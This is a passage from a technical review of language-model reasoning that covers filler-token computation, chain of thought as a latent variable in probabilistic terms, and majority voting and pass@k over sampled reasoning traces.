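| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
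| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 is probably mostly an artefact. For the models with an asterisk, the researchers couldn't force an immediate answer, so they discarded every output in which the model wrote out its reasoning. Models do this more often on hard problems, so the problems that remain are easier. In one set-up, Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its outputs. Opus 4.5 did so in about 61%, and scored 67% on the rest. When the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning, it scored between 57% and 58%.

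Among the other models, only Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gained more than three points in arithmetic. More models gained in multiplication, including several open-weight models. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance, and models that already scored close to 100% had little room to improve.

Larger models don't always benefit more from filler tokens. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested smaller models on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC, using spaces, line breaks, full stops and other symbols as filler. The largest gain was about 12 points, and the smaller of these models tended to benefit from almost any symbol. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained much less than the others. Using more than 64 padding tokens as filler sharply lowered the accuracy of all but one model.

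Baherwani and colleagues found that the wording of filler affects the results, which would be unlikely if filler only gave the model room to compute. They tried 17 kinds, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers, fruits and animals. Counting worked best for Claude Opus 4.5 and did nothing for Qwen3-235B when the prompt contained ten worked examples. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that did the most harm without worked examples helped the most with five or ten. Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy fell from 90.6% to almost zero after a list of animals, but this was because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote very long outputs, not because of how much it computed before answering.

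### What two large models compute over the dots

Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose four tasks with an intermediate value they could look for, and told the models to answer without reasoning. Each prompt included five solved examples with the same filler. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
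|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations also included irrelevant variables, and Kimi K2 got an easier version. DeepSeek V3's net gain on sums of two facts was small, but filler changed many individual answers. With counting as the filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, and others went from right to wrong.

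Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled numbers or letters gave a smaller benefit. Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off, and fell when the filler was very long. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, successfully wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

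The researchers then measured where attention goes in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. Most of the rest goes to the instructions and examples. With filler, the question's share at that layer falls to 3–4%, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with 100. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots. Information that went directly from the question to the answer now mostly passes through the filler.

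The dots' vectors can be read with a method called the *logit lens*, which converts a vector from an intermediate layer directly into token scores, skipping the later layers. When DeepSeek V3 adds two atomic numbers correctly, the first number is readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. When the model gets the answer wrong, both numbers are usually still there but the sum is missing, so the model evidently recalled the facts but failed to add them. With ten dots, the sum was among the ten highest-scoring numbers in 54% of correct cases and 15% of wrong ones.

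Researchers can also recover the intermediate values without knowing them beforehand. Brauer and colleagues subtracted what was common to all questions, then added up the scores over all the dots and the second half of the layers. In the equations, the middle value (79 in the example) was among the two highest-scoring numbers 82% of the time. The two atomic numbers were both in the top two 35% of the time in DeepSeek V3 and 74% of the time in Kimi K2. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 50 highest-scoring tokens raised these figures to 82% and 90%, because it could match the numbers with fragments of the elements' names. Given the tokens from a different question, it almost never found the right values.

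A readable value may still play no part in producing the answer, so the researchers transplanted the stored vectors of the dots from one question to another. The questions in each of 500 pairs added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death and an atomic number. The model then processed the second question using the dots' vectors from the first. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the ranking of most likely next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6% of cases. Complete swaps may have been rare because the answer position can still attend directly to the second question.

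A more precise transplant used sums of two atomic numbers, with 50 dots as filler. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler. Replacing the 41 other positions had little effect and never made the model give the other answer.

The researchers compared filler with written reasoning on 500 sets of equations. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 works through the values at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model writes out its steps, each value appears just before the place where the model writes it. Filler computation looks like an ordinary immediate answer spread over more positions, as the theory would suggest. The comparison uses averages from one task, so it can't establish that filler and written reasoning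 work in entirely different ways.

The equations show that filler can help even when each step depends on the last. DeepSeek V3's 61 layers provide more than enough depth for four short operations. Filler may instead make the model more reliable by giving it more positions at which to pick out the relevant variables and work on them.

### Whether filler only changes how the model reads the prompt

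Filler might help even if the model does no useful computation over it. A row of dots changes the distance between question and answer, spreads attention differently, and may make the prompt resemble texts in which a correct answer follows. This explanation is plausible because the wording of the filler greatly affects how well some models perform.

Changing the position of the filler is one way to test whether it helps by providing extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the word "pause" repeated many times. Filler after the question raised the model's multiplication accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%. Filler before the question raised it only to 73.4% and slightly lowered accuracy in arithmetic. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler placed before the question, so a longer prompt is not enough. Removing the mention of filler from the prompt made no difference,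 so Opus 4.5 was not responding to an instruction. But filler next to the answer could still act as a cue, so the effect of position alone can't show that the gain comes from extra computation.

A more direct test is to block attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did with Qwen3-235B. Without worked examples in the prompt, counting filler raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% with attention blocked. The blocked filler could not have computed anything about the numbers to be multiplied, so nearly all of this small gain must have another cause.

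In DeepSeek V3, by contrast, transplanting the dots' vectors between two questions with identical filler moves the model towards the other question's answer. This should not happen if the dots only marked a pause or shifted attention. The filler therefore contains results that the model uses, though the transplants don't show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from them. A rise in accuracy with filler alone is not enough to show hidden computation in a particular model. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal vectors of closed models such as Claude and Gemini, so the evidence for those models is mainly that filler raises accuracy, but not when it is placed before the question.

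## The reasoning trace as a latent variable

Unlike a row of dots, a written trace varies from one attempt to the next, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of reaching it.

### The formula and its four terms

For a question x, a trace z and an answer y, the sum is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

It runs over every possible trace. Each term multiplies the chance that the model writes that trace by the chance that it then gives the answer y. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, use this formula to treat chain of thought as a problem in Bayesian statistics, which has a name for each part:

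| Name | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | p(z\|x) | How likely the model is to write trace z when it sees only the question |
| Likelihood | p(y\|x,z) | How likely answer y is once trace z is in the text |
| Marginal | p(y\|x) | The chance of answer y, summed over all traces |
| Posterior | p(z\|x,y) | How likely trace z is if we take answer y as given |

Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

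The prior here is the model's probability of sampling a trace, not a belief held before seeing the evidence, so it depends on the wording of the prompt. In the blog post *Statistical mechanics decision making*, Nicolini (2026) points out that adding "think step by step" to a question replaces one prior with another. The new prior may favour sound traces, but also elegant wrong ones.

*Language Model Cascades* (2022), a position paper by Dohan, Xu and colleagues, gave an early general statement of this view. It defines a *cascade* as a probabilistic program whose variables are pieces of text, each sampled from a language model. The three variables in the simplest cascade are the question, the thought and the answer. Others add a verifier's verdict, a call to a calculator or a second model. This framing is useful because one set of statistical methods could then serve all of them, though the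 paper tested little beyond plain sampling. In its one experiment, two copies of a 137-billion-parameter model played Twenty Questions and found the hidden concept in 29% of the tasks.

The likelihood is often close to 0 or 1 because most traces end by stating their result. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that if a trace ends with "The answer is (a)", the answer is (a) with probability 1. All the uncertainty is then in the prior. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the more general version, in which each trace has its own probability distribution over the possible answers.

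### Seventeen times twenty-four

Suppose a model that we ask for 17 × 24 can write only three traces, and always gives the answer that its trace reaches:

| Trace | Working | Answer | Prior | Posterior given 408 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| B | 10 × 24 = 240; 7 × 24 = 168; 240 + 168 = 408 | 408 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| C | 20 × 24 = 480; 3 × 24 = 82; 480 − 82 = 398 | 398 | 0.40 | 0 |

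The most likely single trace is C, which is wrong because 3 × 24 is 72. But the correct answer, 408, has a marginal probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, against 0.40 for 398. Voting over many samples relies on the correct answer being the most likely overall, even when the most likely single trace is wrong.

To get the posterior, we discard C and divide the other two probabilities by their sum, which gives 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58 for A and 0.25 / 0.60 = 0.42 for B. A posterior over traces is always conditional on some answer, which may be wrong. Given the wrong answer in this example, trace C has a posterior probability of 1.

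If the likelihoods are not all 0 or 1, a bad trace can lead to the right answer. Suppose the model still answers 408 one time in ten after writing C. The marginal probability of 408 rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.64, and the posterior probability of C given 408 is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6%. In a collection of traces that ended in the right answer, about one in sixteen would then contain C's false multiplication.

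Real models produce similar cases. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) restarted models from intermediate points of their own traces on AIME problems. Sometimes the original trace, produced by greedy decoding, ended in a wrong answer, while the most common answer among the continuations was right. These cases match the example only loosely, because greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most likely whole trace, and continuations of one trace aren't fresh samples from the prior.

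The difference between favouring likely traces and favouring likely answers also matters for methods that sharpen a model's probabilities. *Power sampling* raises the probability of each complete output to some power and rescales. With a power of 4, the three traces in the example get weights of 0.0150, 0.0039 and 0.0256, so the wrong answer, 398, has a probability of 58%. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue for summing the probabilities of the traces that lead to each answer before sharpening. The weights are then 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 for 408 and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for 398, which gives the right answer a probability of 84%.

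### Why a readable trace counts as latent

In statistics, a latent variable is one that the data leave out. A reasoning trace is latent in this sense when the training data omit the working, as they do in the work of Phan and colleagues. Once a model has answered, a user can read its trace, but that trace is only one draw from the many the model could have written. As Arzhantsev and colleagues point out, one completion doesn't reveal how much support its answer would get from all the possible traces.

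In *latent-space reasoning*, "latent" has a different meaning. It refers to the vectors the model reasons with, which a person can't read. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) explains that the model feeds the last layer's vector, or a transformed version of it, back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, and returns to text only for the answer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that, for a model with vectors of 2,560 numbers, each step could pass on about 2,700 times as many bits as a written token, though the model might not use them all.

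An ordinary chain of thought is therefore a latent variable but not latent-space reasoning. Latent-space reasoning can also occur without a latent variable. If a model feeds back its last layer's output directly, the same question always leads to the same vectors, so there is nothing to sum over. In the *ReGuLaR* method (2026), the model samples each hidden reasoning state from a probability distribution, so the states are both vectors and latent variables in the statistical sense.

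### Two quantities written p(y|x)

Papers often write p(y|x) for two different probabilities. The first, p_direct in this report, is the probability of answer y when the model must answer immediately, without a trace. The second, p_sum, is the marginal probability of y, averaged over the traces the model might write. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) also gives them separate symbols.

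In the example, p_sum for 408 is 0.60. If the same model has to answer immediately, it might output 408 only 20% of the time and a nearby number otherwise. The two probabilities can differ because training doesn't force the model's probability for "408" directly after the question to match the total probability of all the texts that have a trace, such as trace A, between the question and "408".

When a model is free to skip the trace, the direct answer is one term of the sum. Nicolini describes it as the slice in which the trace has length zero. Writing ∅ for the empty trace,

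$$p_{\text{sum}}(y \mid x) = p(\varnothing \mid x)\, p_{\text{direct}}(y \mid x) + \sum_{z \neq \varnothing} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

If a model almost always writes a trace, the first term has almost no weight, so the model's direct answers can differ from its reasoned answers by any amount.

If the model samples its answers, p_direct of the right answer is its accuracy on that question without a trace, and p_sum of the right answer is its accuracy with one. The difference is the benefit of a trace. Kurtulush measured gains of more than 50 points on school and competition mathematics, so the two quantities differ there. In practice, experimenters also change the prompt to get a direct answer, so x differs slightly between the two measurements.

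A perfectly coherent reasoner's confidence before reasoning would equal the average of its confidence after reasoning. If you know that your reasoning will on average leave you 60% confident that the answer is 408, you should be 60% confident already. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested one consequence of it, that nobody should be able to use a starting belief alone to predict which way the belief will move. They had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept certain papers. A second model then read each trace and scored the belief at the beginning and the end from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. A slope of 0.1, for example, would mean that a model starting at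 0.8 moves, on average, 0.05 further upwards than one starting at 0.3.

Slopes were positive across models, topics and prompts, meaning that beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On questions with known outcomes, steeper slopes went with less accurate predictions. However, the scores come from a judge model's interpretation of the text, so the study doesn't directly compare p_direct with p_sum.

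This kind of incoherence, though a fault in a forecaster, is why a trace is worth writing in arithmetic. A coherent reasoner would give 408 a probability of 1 before starting, because the question already determines the answer. A language model has to work the answer out, and its probabilities can be much better afterwards than before.

They can also be worse, because summing over traces adds weight to wrong answers as well as right ones. Nicolini derives that summing helps only if the odds of the right answer against the other answers are higher after the sum than in the direct answer. If traces like C had a prior of 0.85, a model that could guess 408 at once half the time would do better to answer without a trace.

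### When splitting a prediction helps

According to Hu and colleagues, the latent-variable model is useful when the direct mapping from x to y is harder to learn than its two parts, from x to z and from x and z to y. The direct mapping can be harder because of limited serial depth. In *Why think step by step?* (2023), Prystawski, Li and Goodman propose another reason, based on what appears together in the training text.

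Take the question of what climate France's capital has. Wikipedia's page on France gives its capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model trained on them has seen plenty of evidence for each link and little for the two joined together. If it first writes "Paris", it can use the two links one after the other. In symbols, with A for the country, B for the capital and C for the climate,

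$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A)$$

This is the same sum over an intermediate step. It is valid only if B contains all the information A has about C, so that once we know the city, also knowing the country doesn't help us predict the climate.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a simple case, in which each variable in a chain depends on the one before and a learner is trained only on neighbouring pairs. The learner minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls its estimates towards equal probabilities. For neighbours, its best estimate lies between the true probability and an even split. It has no data on variables further apart, so its direct estimate for them is the even split. Chaining the estimates for neighbours gives a weighted average of the true probability, with some weight λ, and the even split, with weight 1 − λ. The systematic error is 1 − λ times that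 of the direct estimate. For example, with two possible values, a true probability of 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the direct estimate is 0.5 and the chained estimate is 0.82.

The experiment uses richer networks. Each has 100 variables with the values 0 or 1, linked at random, with tables that set how the variables influence one another. From 100 such networks the researchers kept the ten with the strongest dependencies between distant variables, because weak ones would leave little for reasoning to recover. For each network they trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on a million samples. They varied which variables appeared together:

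- In the local condition, a sample contained a variable and its near neighbours in the network.
- In the wrong-locality condition, a sample contained neighbours from a different network, so the variables that appeared together had little influence on one another.
- In the fully observed condition, a sample contained nearly all the variables.

In all three, 25 pairs of variables never appeared in the same sample. The model had to estimate the probability of one member of such a pair given the other. It did this either directly (p_direct) or by first generating values for other variables and averaging the result over ten attempts, which approximates p_sum.

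After local training, intermediate variables made the estimates significantly more accurate, and variables the model chose worked about as well as an ideal set chosen by the researchers. Irrelevant variables didn't help, so the extra tokens alone can't explain the gain. After fully observed training, reasoning made no substantial difference. The wrong-locality models had never learned reliable links to chain together. When they failed, their estimates stayed close to each value's overall frequency.

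The trace was also unnecessary when the two variables had appeared together in training. For strongly related pairs of this kind, the local models' direct estimates had a mean squared error of only 0.003 to 0.004. The reasoned estimates had large errors when few traces were sampled, because each trace fixes particular values of the intermediate variables. Local training with reasoning also needed less data. A model trained on all the variables, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do equally well with direct answers.

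These are small models in an artificial world where every fact is a 0 or a 1. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a related test with GPT-4o and three other language models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught the models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall each fact perfectly, and they generally combined the two well when they wrote a trace. Without a trace, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included direct answers to the two-step question for hundreds of other couples.

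Combining two facts about one couple takes only two steps, so a lack of layers is unlikely to be the obstacle. The storage order could be, because a model can't look the facts up in sequence if the second is stored in an earlier layer than the first. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3 8B to store the first kind of fact in its lower layers and the second kind in higher ones, but it still failed to combine them without a reasoning trace. Models could do so when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the same prompt, as the locality account predicts.

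Locality makes a trace more useful, but models don't always need one to combine facts they learned separately. After learning the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, models could often immediately name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. The models had never seen this fact alongside the fact of who created Python either. The difference was that they had learned who created Python in their original training, from many varied texts.

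### Counting traces, and what they explain

Nobody can compute the sum, because with DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary there are about 10⁵¹¹ possible traces of 100 tokens. Dohan and colleagues list the two usual substitutes, which are to search for one highly probable trace and use it in place of all the others, or to sample several traces. In the 17 × 24 example, a perfect search would return trace C and its wrong answer, 398. Sampling gives the right proportions of answers on average, but the proportions in ten samples may be far off.

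Sampling from the posterior is harder still. We can compute the relative weight of a trace we already have by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. But to write a new trace from the posterior token by token, we would have to know how likely each possible opening is to end at 408, which requires another enormous sum. If the likelihood is always 0 or 1, we can instead sample traces from the prior and keep the first that reaches the answer. This takes 1/p(y|x) attempts on average, which is fewer than two for 408 and 10,000 for an answer the model reaches once in 10,000 attempts. Much of the work on search and training is aimed at finding methods that need less computation.

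If a model is shown the question x with its answer y and asked for the reasoning z, its probabilities for z needn't match the posterior in a model that generates z before y. Kim and colleagues show how much the order can matter in a related task, marking each step of a given trace as true or false when the right answer is known. On a set of logic puzzles, prompting four models for the marks gave average agreement with the truth of 38% to 69%, while searching for the marks to which the model gave the highest joint probability with the right answer gave 91% to 96%. On GSM8K the gap was much smaller, 50% to 70% against 61% to 75%, and some of it may come from the effort spent on the search.

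In the formula, z is an exact string of tokens, so "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 times 20 is 340" begin two different traces. Which trace is most likely can therefore depend on how many ways there are to phrase the same reasoning, but the probability of an answer doesn't. Suppose that in the example, A comes in five wordings with a probability of 0.07 each, C in ten wordings with 0.04 each, and B in only one, with 0.25. The most likely trace is now B, which is right. The marginal is still 0.60, because the probabilities of the wordings add up to the same total.

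The same answer can also be written in different ways. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines the chance of a correct answer as a sum over all the correct ways to express it. This is easy when the answer is a number but much harder when it is a computer program because, as Arzhantsev and colleagues note, two programs that implement the same algorithm may differ in names and structure throughout.

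A high marginal probability is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when many of the traces behind it are paraphrases of each other. A hundred samples of C in a hundred wordings all contain the same mistake, that 3 × 24 is 82. Because they repeat one argument, their number shows how readily the model makes that mistake, and they don't count as independent checks of the answer.

Finally, the formula doesn't show whether the words of a trace caused the answer. The joint probability of a trace and an answer always factors into p(z|x) and p(y|x,z), even if the model settled on 408 before writing anything and then produced a plausible calculation to go with it. The posterior of 0.58 for trace A means only that A accompanies 58% of the model's answers of 408.

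A trace can help a model answer correctly without stating any of its reasoning. If a model always writes the same 25 dots as filler tokens, the prior gives that trace probability 1, and the sum has one term, p(y|x, dots). The formula is still correct, and DeepSeek V3 does answer more accurately after the dots, but they don't explain its answer. The likelihood depends on everything the layers compute at the trace's positions, including what the text leaves out. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, argues that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation. It cites findings that they contain information about whether an answer will be correct before the model has written out the relevant reasoning. Even so, a model can compute something early and still depend on having written it down. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to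 change the words and see whether the answer changes to match, as it did when Xin put false arrangements into the models' lists of boxes.

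## Sampling many traces and voting

Nobody can compute the sum over all traces, but sampling can estimate it. In *self-consistency*, or majority voting, the model answers the same question several times at a temperature above 0. A program extracts the final answer from each output and returns the most frequent one, which needn't have more than half the votes. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method as a replacement for greedy decoding. The method needs no further training and no second model.

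### Counting answers

Sampling N times gives N pairs of a trace and an answer. The vote picks

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y)$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the i-th answer is y and 0 otherwise. Dividing an answer's count by N gives an estimate of its marginal probability p(y|x). This is a *Monte Carlo* estimate, which replaces a sum that is too large to compute with an average over random samples. It works because the model writes each trace with its prior probability, so likely traces turn up more often. If an answer has a marginal probability of 0.60, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.10 with 25 traces and 0.05 with 100.

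Voting counts only the final answers, not the traces that led to them. In the 17 × 24 example, traces A and B each add one vote for 408, although their working differs. Voting also does not sample from the posterior given an answer, since all the traces come from the prior. It wastes partial results too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* that a correct piece of working gets no credit if its trace ends in a wrong answer.

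With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was about the same for one version of GPT-3, but only three points for UL2, which started at 4.1%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points.

### A right answer can be present and still lose

In the example, each trace reaches 408 with a probability of 0.60 and 398 with a probability of 0.40. With five traces, 408 wins if at least three of them reach it. The probability of this is

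$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.68$$

Now suppose the model is worse at multiplication, so 408 has probability 0.40 and 398 has 0.60. The table compares the two models.

| Traces | Vote is right, 0.60 per trace | Vote is right, 0.40 per trace | At least one trace is right, 0.40 per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
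| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | almost 1 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | almost 1 |

The last column is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k traces is right. If each trace is right with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Coverage* is the average of pass@k over all the questions in a benchmark. When the weaker model writes 25 traces, the right answer is almost certainly among them, but the vote returns the wrong one 85% of the time. To benefit from high coverage, a user needs a way to recognise the right answer.

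Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a finite sample. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a standard formula for this. If C of N traces are right, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k traces picked at random from the N are all wrong. With 2 right traces out of 10, there are 252 ways to pick five, and 56 of them contain neither right trace, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 0.67, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

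### Why the curves flatten

As the number of traces grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its marginal probability, so the vote converges to the model's most probable answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves this and points out that the proof doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Agreement also settles at a fixed value whether the winner is right or wrong. In small samples, agreement is also inflated. With five traces in the original example, the winning answer gets 70% of the votes on average, although the most probable answer has a probability of only 60%.

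A model might have a 0.60 chance per trace of answering correctly on 70% of a benchmark's questions and a 0.40 chance on the other 30%, with a single rival answer to each question. Majority voting would then be 54% accurate with one trace, 57% with five, 64% with 25 and 69% with 101. Its accuracy could never exceed 70%, because the vote converges to the wrong answer on the other 30% of questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the *modal ceiling*. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct trace, has no such limit and would already be 97% with five traces.

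Accuracy can also rise and then fall as more traces are sampled. Suppose each trace has a 0.90 chance of reaching the right answer on half the questions and a 0.45 chance on the other half. Voting over five traces raises accuracy from 68% to 70%, because the easy questions improve quickly. With 25 traces, accuracy falls to 65%, and it keeps falling towards 50% as the vote picks the wrong answer on more of the harder questions.

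*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looked for such losses in two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, on 198 difficult science problems. Voting slightly raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. These percentages overstate the harm, because a problem the model gets right in one trace out of ten can lose at most ten points. A few problems gained as much as 66 or 70 points, so the average still rose.

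The votes on one question are also sometimes described as correlated, which is true only in a particular sense. Traces that the model samples separately for a fixed question are independent. The correlation appears when the question is picked at random, because one right answer then suggests that the question is easy and that the next trace will be right too. If this correlation is ρ, Bay and Yearick show that for estimating accuracy on the whole benchmark, n traces on one question are worth

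$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

traces on different questions. This never exceeds 1/ρ. In the 70/30 benchmark ρ is about 0.034, so even a million traces on one question reveal no more about average accuracy than 30 traces on 30 questions. This limit concerns measurement, and has no bearing on how many traces a vote needs. For votes between two options, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the error rate converges to the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

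### Repeated sampling from 2024 to 2026

Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 traces per problem from models that are now long outdated. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix real software bugs, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Programs can test such solutions automatically, so the extra coverage was usable, although the tests were unreliable for about a tenth of the SWE-bench problems.

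There was no such test on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting, a reward model or a combination of the two rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Most of the gain from these methods came within the first 100 samples or so.

With thousands of attempts, some right answers may be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's traces that reached right answers on GSM8K and judged over 90% of them to be sound, including most of those for problems it rarely solved. They didn't do the same for MATH, where Pythia-160M, a tiny model, was right in 0.27% of single attempts but reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Guessing seems likely to explain much of that coverage.

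Coverage usually rises more slowly than the average success rate would suggest. If a model has a 0.9 chance of solving each question in one half of a set and a 0.1 chance on the rest, its average is 0.5. If every question had that average chance, five traces would give 97% coverage. Actual coverage is 70%, because the hard questions need many more attempts. Bay and Yearick prove that coverage falls below the prediction from the average whenever questions differ in difficulty. For one common family of difficulty distributions, the share of unsolved questions shrinks as a power of the number of traces, which would explain the long, gradual curves that Brown and colleagues found.

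Newer reasoning models still show a gap between coverage and voting accuracy. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 traces from each of three open models on 150 questions from recent mathematics contests. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer was among the 16 in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among the sampled answers would have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

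### How many traces a question needs

Benchmarks usually give every question the same number of traces, even though some questions need no vote and others can't benefit from one. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this waste in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets, choosing answers by voting, with a reward model, or with an ideal judge that always finds a right answer if there is one. For each question, they found the smallest number of traces, up to 128, that gave the highest accuracy, then divided it by the best single number for the whole dataset. They averaged this ratio over all questions.

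The average ratio was below 1 in 79 of the 84 combinations, and with voting it was never above 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on 500 MATH problems it was 0.09. This table shows why.

| How accuracy changes with more votes | Share of problems | Average best number of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 39% | 1 |
| Always wrong | 8% | 1 |
| Falls | 11% | 3.0 |
| Rises | 38% | 23.6 |
| No clear trend | 3% | 10.9 |

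Problems that voting helps gained 21 points on average, while problems that it hurts lost 12. The first group is also larger, so the best number of traces for the whole dataset is far higher than most problems need.

The ratio probably overstates how many traces anyone could save. The best number of traces for each question is known only in hindsight, and for a problem the model always gets wrong, one trace counts as best only because more would not help. The measure also uses the exact peak of the accuracy curve. If accuracy rises by a tenth of a point between 30 traces and 110, the best number for the dataset is 110, though few people would run 80 more traces for that gain.

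*Adaptive stopping* tries to save traces by using the votes so far to decide when to stop sampling. One simple rule stops once an answer leads its rival by five votes. In the 17 × 24 example, this rule returns 408 with a probability of 0.88 after 19 traces on average, which is slightly better than always sampling 25. On a question where each trace has a 0.99 chance of being correct, it stops after about five traces. If that chance is 0.40, it also stops after 19 traces on average, but usually with the wrong answer. Stopping early saves computation on questions where the model answers consistently, whether or not it is right.

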